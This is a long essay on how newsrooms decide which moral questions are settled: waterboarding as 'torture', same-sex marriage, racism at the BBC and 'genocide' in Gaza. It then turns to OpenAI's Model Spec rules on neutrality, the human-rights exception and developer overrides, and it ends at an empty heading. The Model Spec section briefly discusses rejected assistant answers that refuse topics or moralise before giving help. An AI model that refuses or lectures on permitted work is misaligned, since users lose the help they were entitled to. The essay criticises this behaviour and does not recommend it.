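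Claude Sitton of the *New York Times* is the reporter who best fits their argument. In July 1962 he was at a meeting about registering Black voters, held in a church in Sasser, Georgia, when the county sheriff and his deputies came in to intimidate the people there. Sitton opened his article by quoting the sheriff, who said he wanted "our colored people" to go on living as they had for a hundred years. He described where people stood and what they said, and did not call any of it wrong. The Justice Department sued the sheriff within weeks.

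Eric Alterman drew a different lesson in his review of the book, The Nation's *And the Beat Goes On…*. He called the coverage one of American journalism's finest hours but thought that much of the best reporting required throwing out the rules of objectivity. His example is Harry Ashmore, the editor of the *Arkansas Gazette*, who telephoned a senior Justice Department official to ask for federal intervention during the violence over school integration in Little Rock. The publisher of the *Washington Post* had arranged the call. Ashmore gave up neutrality by lobbying the government, but the call wasn't reporting, and it isn't evidence that the *Gazette* checked its articles any less carefully. Wells had also taken a side, and she continued to check her facts.

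Some statistical evidence supports the view that coverage changed opinion. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 found that non-violent protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, influenced news coverage, speeches in Congress and public opinion on civil rights. The study does not compare detached articles with opinionated ones, so it supports Myrdal's argument for publicity more than it supports Sitton's style.

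A calm style may matter less than it seems, since the Memphis reporter who found Moss's killing decent and orderly also wrote calmly, as did the *Times* reporters who listed the crimes of lynched men. Sitton's reporting was different because he went to the church, saw for himself what the sheriff did, and reported on the people the sheriff was threatening. His restraint worked because his readers already believed that citizens should be able to register to vote without armed men standing over them. They lacked the facts, which he could supply without telling them what to conclude.

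Omission is the best supported of the three failures. It occurred throughout the period, from the missing defence of lynched men to the missing broadcasts in Jackson, and the evidence includes court records and the newspapers' own admissions as well as critics' complaints. Open advocacy is nearly as well documented in the white Southern press. There are also cases of balancing a wrong. NBC gave a defender of racial separation equal standing with King, and CBS applied its long-standing policy of balance between opposing views to its Birmingham documentary. But good examples are few, and nobody seems to have counted them as the Boykoffs counted articles on climate change. A Mississippi editor who gave Black and white residents an equal hearing would have done better than most local competitors, but not as well as Wells, who found out which side was telling the truth.

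## How newsrooms moved moral questions between contested and settled

In 1960 NBC could present racial separation as one side of an argument, and no American network would do so now. At some point editors moved that question from contested to settled, but newsrooms rarely announce such decisions, so it is hard to say who made this one or why. Four later cases are easier to trace. In three of them, journalists argued about whether they could use a particular word ("torture", "racist" or "genocide"), and they gave their reasons in memos, rulings and interviews.

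People who agree that something is wrong can still dispute whether a particular act counts, as in Sulzberger's example of torture. A reporter who calls the act torture rejects the accused's denial, while one who avoids the word leaves the question open. The exception for human-rights violations in OpenAI's Model Spec raises the same difficulty, because people can dispute whether an act is a violation.

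### Waterboarding and "torture"

In waterboarding, interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. The CIA did this to terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 2001, and newspapers began covering it heavily in 2004. *Torture at Times* (Desai, Pineda and colleagues, 2010), a Harvard student project, examined how the four American newspapers with the largest daily circulations had described the practice over more than a century. The students searched for "waterboarding" and its older names, such as "water cure", and kept 668 articles. For each, they recorded whether the newspaper itself called the practice torture or clearly implied that it was, and they counted quotations from other people separately.

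| News articles calling waterboarding torture, or implying it | 1901–1925 | 1931–2001 | 2002–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 10 of 84 | 44 of 54 | 2 of 143 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 8 of 43 | 26 of 27 | 3 of 63 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | none found | too few to compare | 1 of 63 |
| *USA Today* | not yet founded | none found | 0 of 18 |

One of the two recent *New York Times* articles was about Chile. Over the whole period, the paper used the word or implied it in 28 of 33 articles about other countries, but in only 16 of 208 about the United States.

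Desai and colleagues conclude that the newspapers abandoned a consensus that had lasted almost a century, but their figures for 1901 to 1925 don't fit this. The main story in those years was American soldiers' use of the "water cure" on Filipinos, and the newspapers mostly avoided the word "torture" then too. But they didn't avoid it every time Americans were accused. In 1983 the *New York Times* reported that former inmates of a Texas jail had testified that they "were tortured" with towels and water. Federal prosecutors had charged the sheriff, and nobody in Washington was defending him. The newspapers seem to have become cautious when the national government was responsible and its officials were defending themselves.

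The drop from over 80 per cent to under 2 per cent may also exaggerate the change. One of the older names the students searched for was "water torture", and an article that used this name would almost certainly count as calling the practice torture. The search could have missed an article from 1950 that described the method without naming it. This could inflate the middle column, but it can't explain why the newspapers almost never used the word after 2002.

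Editors explained the change by pointing to the political dispute over the word "torture". Scott Kraft of the *Los Angeles Times* said in 2007 that it had become "a politically charged word", according to WNYC Studios' *Waterboarding and Torture*. iMediaEthics' *Study Finds 4 Biggest U.S. newspapers no longer calling Waterboarding Torture* collected responses to the Harvard count. Cameron Barr of the *Washington Post* said his paper had stopped using the word in its own voice once it became contentious, though it often quoted others who used it. Bill Keller, the executive editor of the *New York Times*, called the study "somewhat misleading and tendentious". He said that when using a word amounted to taking sides in a political dispute, the paper gave readers the information to decide for themselves. In this case, he said, it described waterboarding vividly and reported that human-rights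 advocates and international agreements condemned it as torture.

Keller had a point, since readers who know exactly what the interrogators did know most of what matters. He also said that the paper usually called the practice "brutal", but up to 2008 its usual word was "harsh". Greg Sargent of the *Washington Post* replied that avoiding "torture" took the Bush administration's side. That goes a little too far, because a reporter can write "harsh" without saying that waterboarding is legal. But the newspapers had called waterboarding torture for seventy years and stopped when the government objected to the word, which makes it less plausible that avoiding it was neutral.

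Uncertainty was not why the editors avoided the word. Between 2005 and 2008, 11 of 20 *New York Times* editorials that mentioned waterboarding called it torture or implied that it was. Keller wrote in 2013, "Of course, I regard waterboarding as torture." The *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages took a different view, and only 1 of 38 pieces called it torture or implied that it was.

The *New York Times* changed its rule on the word "torture" in August 2014. Baquet (2014), in *The Executive Editor on the Word ‘Torture’*, gave two reasons. First, reporters now knew far more about the programme, including that the CIA had waterboarded one detainee 183 times. Second, the Justice Department had made clear that it would not prosecute, so people were arguing less about whether the methods broke the law and more about whether they worked. The legal meaning of "torture" therefore mattered less than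 the ordinary one, which Baquet gave as intentionally inflicting pain to make someone talk.

The first reason is sound but came late, because the figure of 183 had been public since 2009. The second is odd, since a decision not to prosecute is not evidence of what the interrogators did. Freedom of the Press Foundation (2014) quoted the journalist Jon Schwarz, who said that the paper's refusal to say "torture" had helped the government avoid prosecuting, and that the lack of prosecutions then allowed the paper to use the word. Nobody has shown that a different word would have led to trials, but Schwarz was right that Baquet had made the paper's language depend on a decision by the accused government.

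Baquet didn't mention that others had just called the treatment torture. Verdict's *The Reclamation of Torture* (2014), by a lawyer for one of the prisoners, describes a court ruling that summer that plainly did so. On 1 August President Obama said, "We tortured some folks." In PressThink's *Wrong side of your Orwell, mister editor* (2014), Rosen argues that the *Times* had been practising the "production of innocence", by which he means publicly showing that it had no side. It could print "torture" in quotations, book reviews and editorials because somebody else was responsible for the word, and once the president had used it, the news staff could use it too without appearing to take a side.

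The timing supports Rosen, though reporters had been pressing for the change for months and the *Times*'s usage had already begun to change. HuffPost's *Torture and the Times* cites a 2012 study that found the *Times* chose "torture" over a euphemism 60 per cent of the time. Hallin's account also explains the earlier change better than the later one. Officials made the question contested by disputing the word, but the *Times* changed its rule even though they never came to agree about it. Obama and his attorney general had called waterboarding torture in 2009, while former vice-president Dick Cheney was still defending it in 2014.

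### Same-sex marriage

In the spring of 2013 the US Supreme Court heard two cases on same-sex marriage. Pew Research Center's *News Coverage Conveys Strong Momentum for Same-Sex Marriage* (2013) examined how journalists covered them in 488 stories from newspapers, websites, television and radio. A story counted as supportive if statements in favour outnumbered statements against by at least two to one, and as opposed if the reverse was true. By this measure, 47 per cent of the stories were supportive, 9 per cent were opposed, and 44 per cent were mixed or neutral. The public was much more evenly divided, with 51 per cent in favour of legal same-sex marriage and 42 per cent against.

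Townhall's *New Study Finds Media Bias in Gay Marriage Coverage* (2013) understandably took the count as evidence of bias. The court had not ruled, most states still prohibited same-sex marriage, and Obama had opposed it until the previous year. If reporters are supposed to present both sides of a live political dispute, five supportive stories for every opposed one looks like a failure. Opinion writing doesn't explain the imbalance, which was almost the same in reported stories (47 to 8) as in commentary (48 to 10).

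But Pew counted statements from every source, including the people in the news, and much of the news was about politicians who had changed their minds. Two-thirds of the stories about public figures' announcements were supportive. When Senator Rob Portman, a Republican, endorsed same-sex marriage, a *New York Times* blog gave his reasons and quoted no opponent. Of the stories about the court arguments, where lawyers spoke for both sides, 67 per cent were mixed or neutral. Pew also noted that outlets ran many profiles of the plaintiffs and other gay people in the week of the hearings, with few opposing voices. Reporters had to cover the announcements, but editors chose to run the profiles, so the objection has some force against those.

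This dispute was also partly about words. Hardly anyone in 2013 defended discrimination, but people disagreed about whether the law discriminated. Supporters said that excluding gay couples from marriage was discrimination, while some opponents said that marriage by definition joined a man and a woman, so the law excluded nobody. A reporter who called the subject a civil-rights issue had already accepted much of the supporters' case. Nearly half the stories included the argument that marriage was a civil-rights issue, while 18 per cent included the most common opposing argument, that same-sex marriage would harm society and traditional families. Only 8 per cent of the stories were mainly about the ethics of the question, so editors were not following a moral argument that they had set out for their readers.

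Pew's figures can't show that any newsroom had decided the matter was settled, but two years later some did so openly. BuzzFeed News wrote in its January 2015 standards guide that on several subjects, including civil rights and equality for gay and transgender people, "there are not two sides". That June the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that states must allow same-sex couples to marry. PennLive, a newspaper site in Pennsylvania, promptly announced that it would no longer print letters or opinion articles against same-sex marriage, just as it would not print racist or antisemitic ones. Readers objected, and the editors partly retreated within days.

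BuzzFeed named the moral principle it was applying, while PennLive mostly cited the court's decision. That decision settled what the law required, but people could still argue that it was wrong, as four of the nine justices had just done.

### Racism at the BBC

The BBC declared racism a settled question much earlier. Hugh Greene, its director-general from 1960 to 1969, had reported from Nazi Germany until the government expelled him in 1939. In his collected speeches, *The Third Floor Front*, he said those years taught him to hate intolerance. In a 1965 speech in Rome, he said the BBC tried to be impartial on day-to-day public issues but was not neutral about basic moral values, and that he did not think it should be impartial about "racialism". Pulse's *The BBC on basic moral values* (2009) quotes a 1972 internal BBC document that made this a rule. According to the document, the BBC could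 not be neutral between justice and injustice or between tolerance and intolerance, because it stood within "the consensus about basic moral values".

Greene gave reasons for his position, but the position did little to settle which things were racist. In 1967, while he was still in charge, campaigners delivered a petition against *The Black and White Minstrel Show*, in which white singers performed in blackface. The BBC went on broadcasting the show until 1978. BBC managers who agreed that racism was wrong could keep the show because they didn't accept that it was racist.

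The same gap opened again in July 2019, over Trump's "go back" remark to four congresswomen. According to the transcript in Ofcom (2019), Dan Walker interviewed a Trump supporter on *BBC Breakfast*, then turned to his co-presenter, Naga Munchetty. She said that whenever someone had told her, as a woman of colour, to go back to where she came from, it "was embedded in racism", and added that she wasn't accusing anyone of anything. Walker asked how she felt hearing it from Trump. She said "Furious", and that a man in that position apparently thought it was okay "to skirt the lines" with such language. She agreed with Walker that Trump's use of it made others feel free to use it too.

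In September, the BBC's Executive Complaints Unit partly upheld a viewer's complaint. According to the unit's letter, quoted in BBC News' *BBC gives more detail on Naga Munchetty ruling*, Munchetty was entitled to describe the phrase as racist because she was speaking from experience and relying on "a generally accepted interpretation of that phrase". But the unit held that she had also criticised Trump's possible motive and the likely consequences of what he said, both of which were open to debate.

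The distinction makes sense in principle, since anyone can study how people use the words "go back", whereas Trump's reasons for using them are harder to know. But it doesn't fit the broadcast very well, because Trump's supporter had just told viewers that Trump chose the words to put the four women back at the centre of attention. When Munchetty said that it was "not enough to do it just to get attention", she was judging a motive that his supporter had offered. The unit also did not rule on Walker, who had asked Munchetty for her opinion.

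BBC journalists immediately protested the ruling. Press Gazette quoted Carrie Gracie, a prominent presenter, who described unease among colleagues "for whom 'go back' = racist". Dozens of Black actors and other public figures joined the protest, and on 30 September the director-general, Tony Hall, overturned the decision. In *Director-General email on ECU ruling*, Hall (2019) told staff, "Racism is racism and the BBC is not impartial on the topic." The unit had not disputed this. It had ruled on Munchetty's comments about Trump, and Hall wrote only that those comments were not enough to justify upholding the complaint.

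Ofcom assessed the programme a week later and gave much fuller reasons. It held that a news item about "language widely understood as racist" need not include anyone to defend the language. It considered the argument about Trump himself a political controversy, which required due impartiality. It found that the programme had provided this by reporting his denial, playing a clip of him and interviewing his supporter. Ofcom also took into account the programme's informal style and Walker's direct questions. It criticised the BBC for publishing neither the unit's full reasoning nor Hall's.

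Ofcom's reasoning is better than Hall's because another editor could apply it. But it depends on the phrase "widely understood", which leaves open how many people must understand the words as racist, and in which country. British politicians of all parties had condemned Trump's remarks, but the US House of Representatives called them racist in a vote that divided almost entirely by party.

### "Genocide" in coverage of Gaza

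Under the 1948 Genocide Convention, killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part. The same test applies to some other acts, such as deliberately imposing conditions that would destroy the group. An army can therefore kill many civilians and commit grave war crimes without committing genocide. Gaza's health ministry counted more than 70,000 Palestinians killed by the end of 2025 in Israel's campaign in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack that killed about 1,200 people in October 2023. Most of the argument over whether to call the campaign genocide concerns intent.

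The best-documented guidance comes from the *New York Times*. In April 2024 The Intercept published extracts from an internal memo that the paper's standards and international editors had first sent to staff the previous November. The editors told reporters that "genocide" had a specific meaning in international law and that the paper should generally use it only in that sense. They also set a high bar for quoting accusations of genocide, unless the speaker was making a substantive argument from the legal definition. They discouraged "slaughter" and "massacre" too, saying that such words often convey more emotion than information. The *Times* replied that it routinely issued such guidance to ensure accuracy and consistency.

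The rule on quotation is stricter than the one the paper had applied to waterboarding, when reporters could quote anyone who said "torture". The stricter rule has a real justification, since protesters often use "genocide" to mean any mass killing, and a reader could mistake the quotation for a legal claim. But the accusation was an important part of the news, and reporters could have addressed the confusion by printing the legal definition beside the quotation.

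The case for keeping the word "genocide" out of a newspaper's own voice is stronger. Reporters rarely know what a cabinet intends, and Israel says that its target is Hamas and that it has tried to spare civilians. Many journalists also misread the International Court of Justice's first order in South Africa's case against Israel, issued in January 2024, and reported that the court had found a "plausible" case of genocide. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later explained in a BBC interview that the court had found that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, but had not decided whether the accusation was plausible.

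Critics answer that waiting for the court takes too long. Bosnia brought its genocide case against Serbia in 1993, and the court ruled in 2007. The Convention requires states to prevent genocide as well as punish it, which they can't do if nobody may use the word until the killing is over. The critics can also cite a growing number of organisations that have examined the evidence. Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide, the Israeli group B'Tselem agreed in July 2025, and so did a United Nations commission of inquiry that September. The International Association of Genocide Scholars passed a resolution saying the same with 86 per cent of the vote, though only about 28 per cent of its members took part. Israel rejects all these findings as false and biased.

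The *Times* has not always waited for a court ruling before using the word "genocide". In 2004, after studying scholars' definitions, it decided that its reporters could write "Armenian genocide" without qualification. No international court had ruled on those killings, and the American government did not formally recognise them as genocide until years later. By 2004 historians had spent decades in the archives, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, and the paper was relying on the strength of the historical evidence rather than on a verdict.

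Other outlets differ on whether to call Israel's actions genocide. Al Jazeera uses the word in its own voice. The *Times* let its opinion writers argue about it, as it had with torture. In July 2025 it published an essay by the historian Omer Bartov, who said that Israel was committing genocide, and, a week later, a column by Bret Stephens, who said that it was not.

### What each test would have decided

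Editors in these cases appealed to agreement among political leaders, to public opinion, to the law and to their own judgment. These four tests would often have led to different conclusions.

| Question | Political leaders | Public opinion | Law | Newsroom's own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was waterboarding torture? (2007) | Contested | Yes | Yes by precedent, no according to the Justice Department | Yes at the *New York Times* |
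| Should same-sex marriage be legal? (spring 2013) | Contested | Contested | Differed by state | Differed by outlet |
| Was "go back" racist? (2019) | Yes in Britain, contested in the United States | Yes | No ruling on the remark | Yes at the BBC |
| Was Israel committing genocide? (2025) | Contested | Contested | No final judgment | Differed by outlet |

Agreement among leaders is the most easily observed sign that a moral question is settled, and an editor who follows it is unlikely to be accused of partisanship. But it is less reliable when one of those leaders is accused of wrongdoing, as with waterboarding.

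Public opinion is harder for a government to control. In a CNN poll of November 2007, 69 per cent of Americans said that waterboarding was torture, so an editor who followed the majority would have used the word seven years before Baquet did. In an Ipsos poll of July 2019, 65 per cent said that telling minority Americans to "go back" was racist. Majorities are good evidence of what an ordinary word means, but whether a government is committing genocide depends on what it intends, and majorities are poor evidence of that. It therefore gives a reporter little help that half of American voters in a Quinnipiac poll of August 2025 thought Israel was committing genocide and 35 per cent did not. A majority also cannot settle whether a cause is just, as the polls on the sit-ins showed.

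The law offers published definitions and requires judges to give reasons, and it had both for waterboarding. In 1947 an American military commission sentenced a Japanese defendant, Masatoshi Sawamura, to thirty years' hard labour for offences that included water torture of American prisoners. But the international definition of torture requires "severe" pain or suffering, and in 2002 Justice Department lawyers argued that physical pain was severe only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. A newspaper that defers to the law still has to decide which legal interpretation to accept. A court can also settle only the legal question. If one Supreme Court justice had voted differently in 2015, PennLive's reasoning would have required it to stop printing letters in favour of same-sex marriage.

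Editors can decide fastest by using their own judgment, and on waterboarding that would have served *New York Times* readers better than the rule the paper followed. But this method also gives outsiders the least to check. The *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion pages judged the same facts differently, and Hall reversed the Munchetty ruling without explaining where the complaints unit had gone wrong. By contrast, when the BBC changed its approach to climate change, it sent staff a briefing explaining why.

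A newsroom can reduce the risk by choosing its definition before it knows who the accused will be, publishing it, and applying it to everyone. This would make the decision more objective, since readers could compare the newsroom's articles with its definition and with one another. It would have settled the waterboarding case in 2004, because the newspapers only had to describe the CIA as they had described foreign interrogators. Baquet's definition would first need the word "severe", because without it the definition would cover a single slap. On Gaza, editors would have to say what evidence of intent had convinced them when they used "genocide" without a court's ruling in other cases, and then check whether the evidence in Gaza was as strong. Consistency would have helped much less with same-sex marriage in 2013, because the two sides disagreed about what marriage was, and the newspapers'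 past usage reflected the definition that supporters wanted to change.

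## How OpenAI's Model Spec separates settled from contested moral questions

If an editor publishes a definition of torture before knowing who will be accused, readers can check the newspaper's choices against it. OpenAI has published rules of this kind for moral questions in general. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec sets them out in detail under the heading "Assume an objective point of view".

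### Four kinds of question

In that edition, OpenAI gives a different instruction for each kind of question. On factual questions, such as whether the earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support". On matters of taste, such as a liking for anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually explain what the law says, which social norms apply and how cultures differ, "without taking a stance". In role-play and creative writing it should do what the user asks, which can include writing a villain with partisan views.

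The instruction on moral questions requires the assistant to be informative as well as neutral. An answer that only called euthanasia a personal matter would take no stance, but it would leave out the laws and the reasons people give for their views. On sensitive topics, the assistant should avoid "subjective terms" unless it quotes them or cites a source, much as the *New York Times* handled "torture" before 2014. It should also describe less mainstream traditions with context and respect. OpenAI's example is the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that critics object to some rulings on human-rights grounds. The rejected answer says that modern courts should probably replace them.

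The assistant's answer depends heavily on how it classifies a question, and OpenAI gives no procedure for doing that. In one of its examples, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, which could be a question about taste, facts or morals. The approved answer notes that a shelter dog costs less and adopting it may save a life, while a breeder's dog has a more predictable temperament. The rejected answer recommends adoption and lists ethical considerations first. OpenAI objects that an "overly moralistic tone might alienate" people who have good reasons to use a breeder. The rejected answer is pushy, but it also mentions that puppy mills may put profit above the animals' welfare, which the approved answer leaves out. A buyer would want to know that whatever they decided, and OpenAI could have kept the fact while dropping the recommendation.

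In two other examples, the assistant says yes. Asked whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, it replies "Absolutely!" Asked whether it is okay for a user to enjoy reading erotica with their wife, it says this is perfectly okay if both are comfortable with it. Many devout Christians and Muslims would disagree with the second answer. OpenAI seems to treat private conduct between consenting adults as a matter of personal choice, even where a religious tradition treats it as a moral question. This moral view is reasonable, but OpenAI does not list it as an exception to the rule against taking a stance.

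### The exception for human-rights violations

The one exception the Model Spec lists is for "fundamental human rights violations". In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI gives the examples "Is genocide justified?" and "Should slavery be legal?" and tells the assistant to "clearly state these are wrong". In newsroom terms, OpenAI treats these questions as settled and most other moral questions as contested.

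The exception does not define or list the violations it covers. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights would supply a long list, since it prohibits slavery and torture but also grants everyone periodic holidays with pay. The word "fundamental" presumably excludes the holidays, but what else it excludes is less clear. The United Nations human-rights office calls child marriage a violation, yet several American states still allow some people to marry before they are eighteen. An assistant could read the exception as requiring it to say that child marriage is wrong, or could equally read the general rule as requiring it only to describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives.

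OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026) that its rules should be clear enough for a reader to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader would recognise as clearly following or breaking them. The exception meets this standard for slavery but not for child marriage. OpenAI allows for judgment calls in marginal cases, but child marriage is hardly marginal, since UNICEF estimates that about twelve million girls marry before eighteen each year.

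Both of OpenAI's examples concern whether a practice is acceptable, not whether a particular act is an instance of it. The assistant should therefore answer with a plain no when asked whether genocide is justified. The exception gives no guidance on whether a particular army is committing genocide, which is a question of fact and law.

### "False neutrality" and "blanket condemnation"

Later in the same principle, OpenAI adds a second, broader test that applies even when nobody's rights are at stake. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI tells the assistant to answer plainly, without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications", where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". If someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, OpenAI wants the assistant to say "Yes, of course they should!" rather than call the question complex.

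In another example, the user demands a one-word answer to whether it would be okay to misgender one person (refer to them as the wrong gender) to stop a nuclear war. OpenAI approves "Yes" and rejects both "No" and a reply about the many factors to consider. Google's Gemini was ridiculed in early 2024 for giving the opposite answer to a very similar question, which may be why OpenAI chose this one. The heading describes the answer as clear "despite it being potentially offensive to some", so the risk of offence is not enough reason to be neutral.

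But both examples are easy, and neither explains what makes an opposing perspective "valid". If a perspective is valid because many people hold it, the morality of slavery was ambiguous in 1850. If it is valid because good reasons support it, someone has to weigh the moral arguments before deciding whether the assistant should stay neutral. Either OpenAI does this in advance or the model does it during the conversation.

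In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI also warns against going too far. The assistant may explain that some theories or practices have no factual support, but it should not "offer blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user". This is hard to reconcile with the exception, because "slavery is wrong" is a blanket condemnation. OpenAI may mean that the assistant should condemn the practice without lecturing the person who asked. Other examples support that reading. OpenAI rejects an answer about Independence Day for its heavy emphasis on "critical reflection and activism". In the March 2026 post, it rejects a reply that makes a user address ethical questions before getting help with a business plan for a tobacco company. On this reading, the assistant would tell a user who defended slavery that it is wrong, and why, but would not keep trying to change the user's mind. OpenAI gives no example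 of such a conversation, though one would show how the two instructions fit together.

OpenAI also says the assistant should remind users who insist on a verdict that its answer does not necessarily reflect its developer's point of view. In the example, a user says they will be punished unless the assistant picks a side, and the assistant replies that it is flipping an imaginary coin, which lands on "YES". The approved reply omits the reminder, though the coin toss makes it obvious that the answer is arbitrary.

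### How much space each view gets

When a topic has several sides, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each. According to the October 2025 edition, it should also give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Weight-of-evidence reporting uses evidential support as its standard, but acceptance is a different measure, and OpenAI does not say which matters more when the two conflict. In a country where most people reject evolution, for example, acceptance would favour the majority view even though the evidence supports evolution. The instruction on factual questions implies that evidence should prevail in that case.

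Evidence can settle only part of a moral dispute, so on moral questions the assistant probably has to rely more on how widely each view is accepted. OpenAI does not say whose acceptance counts. If asked whether homosexuality is wrong, an assistant would give each side very different weight if it measured opinion in Kampala rather than Amsterdam.

The first draft of the Spec, from May 2024, drew a similar complaint. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that popular opinion seemed to determine "attention and truth" and called the approach vaguely "both sidesist". The objection about truth goes too far, because OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) asked for evidence-based answers and warned against overemphasising opinions that "lack substantial backing", though "backing" could mean either evidence or supporters. The critique recommended training the model to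 identify factual claims and value judgments and keep them apart.

OpenAI's example about taxes shows why this is good advice. When asked whether taxes on the wealthy should go up, the assistant gives each side one paragraph. Supporters say higher taxes would pay for public services and be fairer, and opponents say they could discourage investment and drive money abroad. The assistant ends by noting that the decision also depends on values about fairness and efficiency. Economists have studied how much money leaves when taxes rise, but the approved answer mentions only that this could happen. A user would learn each side's arguments but not how large the effect is, although OpenAI's own rule calls for attention to evidential support. The BBC's main bulletin made a similar mistake over the claim about forty new hospitals.

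The two-sided form suits affirmative action better, since much of that dispute is about what fairness requires. OpenAI approves two answers to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the assistant says it has no opinions on the subject but can present varying perspectives. In the other, it says it believes the topic is complex, gives each side a sentence, and asks for the user's view. Rosen would probably object to the first answer because the assistant asks to be trusted for having no standpoint. The second answer shifts the focus from the assistant to the dispute.

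### Who can change the default

OpenAI does not impose this neutrality on everyone. The February 2025 edition gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. Nobody outside the company can change platform-level rules, which mostly prohibit serious harms. Developers, the businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models, can give instructions within those rules, and users can give instructions within the limits developers set. OpenAI's defaults apply until someone overrides them. A user or developer has to override a user-level default explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. For instance, someone who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted it to swear.

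Objectivity is a user-level default. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI says that truthfulness and objectivity are "anchors for trust and predictability" and should not "quietly drift based on vibes". If a user's messages suggest strong opposition to euthanasia, the assistant should not start agreeing to please them. If the same user asks for a speech against euthanasia, the assistant can write one, and both know it is arguing for one side.

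The assistant is supposed to write that speech under a separate user-level default, which is to generally fulfil requests for perspectives from "any point of an opinion spectrum". In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI applies this default to requests for an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys, a critique of OpenAI for not releasing all its models openly, and an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer on Stalin acknowledges that his regime caused millions of deaths, then makes the argument, beginning with industrialisation, and OpenAI treats a refusal as a violation.

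A history student might similarly ask for the strongest argument a slaveholder could have made in 1850. The human-rights exception is part of a user-level default, so an explicit request can presumably set it aside. The Stalin example suggests that the assistant would help while supplying the context. OpenAI's rules against hateful content and violent extremism, which the Model Spec cites alongside the exception, would still limit the answer.

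Developers can also change the default without users knowing. In one example, a developer tells the assistant to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it says no and calls the policy inherently contradictory. OpenAI approves this reply, although its commentary acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. In February 2025, OpenAI justified giving developers broad latitude partly by saying that those who restrict their users too much will be less competitive. Competition may discourage excessive refusals, because users notice them, but it is much less effective against a hidden slant.

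ChatGPT users have more protection. Under the October 2025 edition, the assistant in ChatGPT must not let third-party customisation introduce biases or omissions that "could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions". In its March 2026 post, OpenAI also points to its commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products through system messages, the instructions it inserts into conversations. The commitment partly answers a worry Mowshowitz raised about the February 2025 edition in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that whoever controls the highest level of authority could point the system at any objective. OpenAI can still rewrite the Spec itself, but readers could at least compare the new text with the old.

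### "No topic is off limits"

OpenAI expects the assistant to discuss a polarising topic even when it stays neutral about the answer. Under the principle "No topic is off limits", worded identically in the February and October 2025 editions, OpenAI calls refusing to discuss such a topic "itself a form of agenda" because a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

The example is a question about Tiananmen Square. OpenAI rejects a reply that the subject is beyond the assistant's scope, as well as a pleasant description of the square's monuments and celebrations that leaves out the killings of 1989. The approved answer describes the protests and massacre and explains that the Chinese government censors discussion of them. The principle is only a guideline, so context can override it. A cooking app's assistant, for example, could presumably decline to discuss Tiananmen Square as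 off-topic.

If a refusal to discuss a topic endorses the status quo, a refusal to take a stance might do so as well. OpenAI could reply that a user who hears the best arguments on each side can reach a conclusion, while one who hears nothing is left with the prevailing view. This is a good reply if the assistant really presents those arguments. It is weaker if the answer consists mostly of current laws and social norms, because these describe the status quo and can make it seem like the natural starting point. An assistant that followed the general rule in 1850 would have had to explain the laws that protected slavery and present the abolitionists' arguments without saying that they were right. The exception now covers slavery, but OpenAI wrote it long after almost everyone had come to agree that slavery was wrong.

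### OpenAI's reasons for neutrality

In the October 2025 edition's commentary, OpenAI gives fairness as one reason for its approach and names scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse as influences. It accepts that the assistant may therefore "remain neutral on topics some consider morally wrong or offensive". OpenAI defends this by saying the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

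Scientific objectivity supports only part of this policy. Scientists use shared methods to reach conclusions, and they do not remain neutral once the evidence is clear. Deliberative discourse, in which people exchange reasons before they decide, is a better model for answering questions about euthanasia, because the assistant can supply reasons and leave the decision to the user.

Another reason is autonomy. In the same edition, under "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". It tells the assistant not to steer users through manipulation, hidden facts, selective emphasis or refusals to engage. But people can hear a friend's opinion on abortion and still form their own, so the argument from autonomy is stronger against covert steering than against an openly stated view. It applies more strongly to a company than to a friend,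 because OpenAI would be giving the same opinion in a very large number of conversations.

OpenAI comes closer to this point in its March 2026 post. It writes that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That sentence is about obeying instructions, but the same worry applies to answering moral questions. OpenAI adds that models often face problems with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that intelligence alone cannot determine which trade-offs to make. It concludes that even very capable models need public rules that people can debate and change.

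OpenAI's case for public rules is strong, and it is best understood as a reason to keep the company's moral judgments few and visible. It doesn't require OpenAI to avoid such judgments, which the company could hardly do. OpenAI has already decided that slavery is wrong, that consenting adults may read erotica together and that opposition to affirmative action is a legitimate position. Disagreement also doesn't show that a question has no correct answer, since people disagreed about slavery too.

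The March 2026 post also describes who makes these judgments. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI also collects public feedback. It compares the Spec to a constitution combined with case law, in which worked examples help determine what the general principles mean. But OpenAI gives no test for when a moral question should move from contested to settled, so an outsider who wanted to add child marriage to the exception would not know what evidence might persuade the company.

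### How the rule changed from 2024 to 2026

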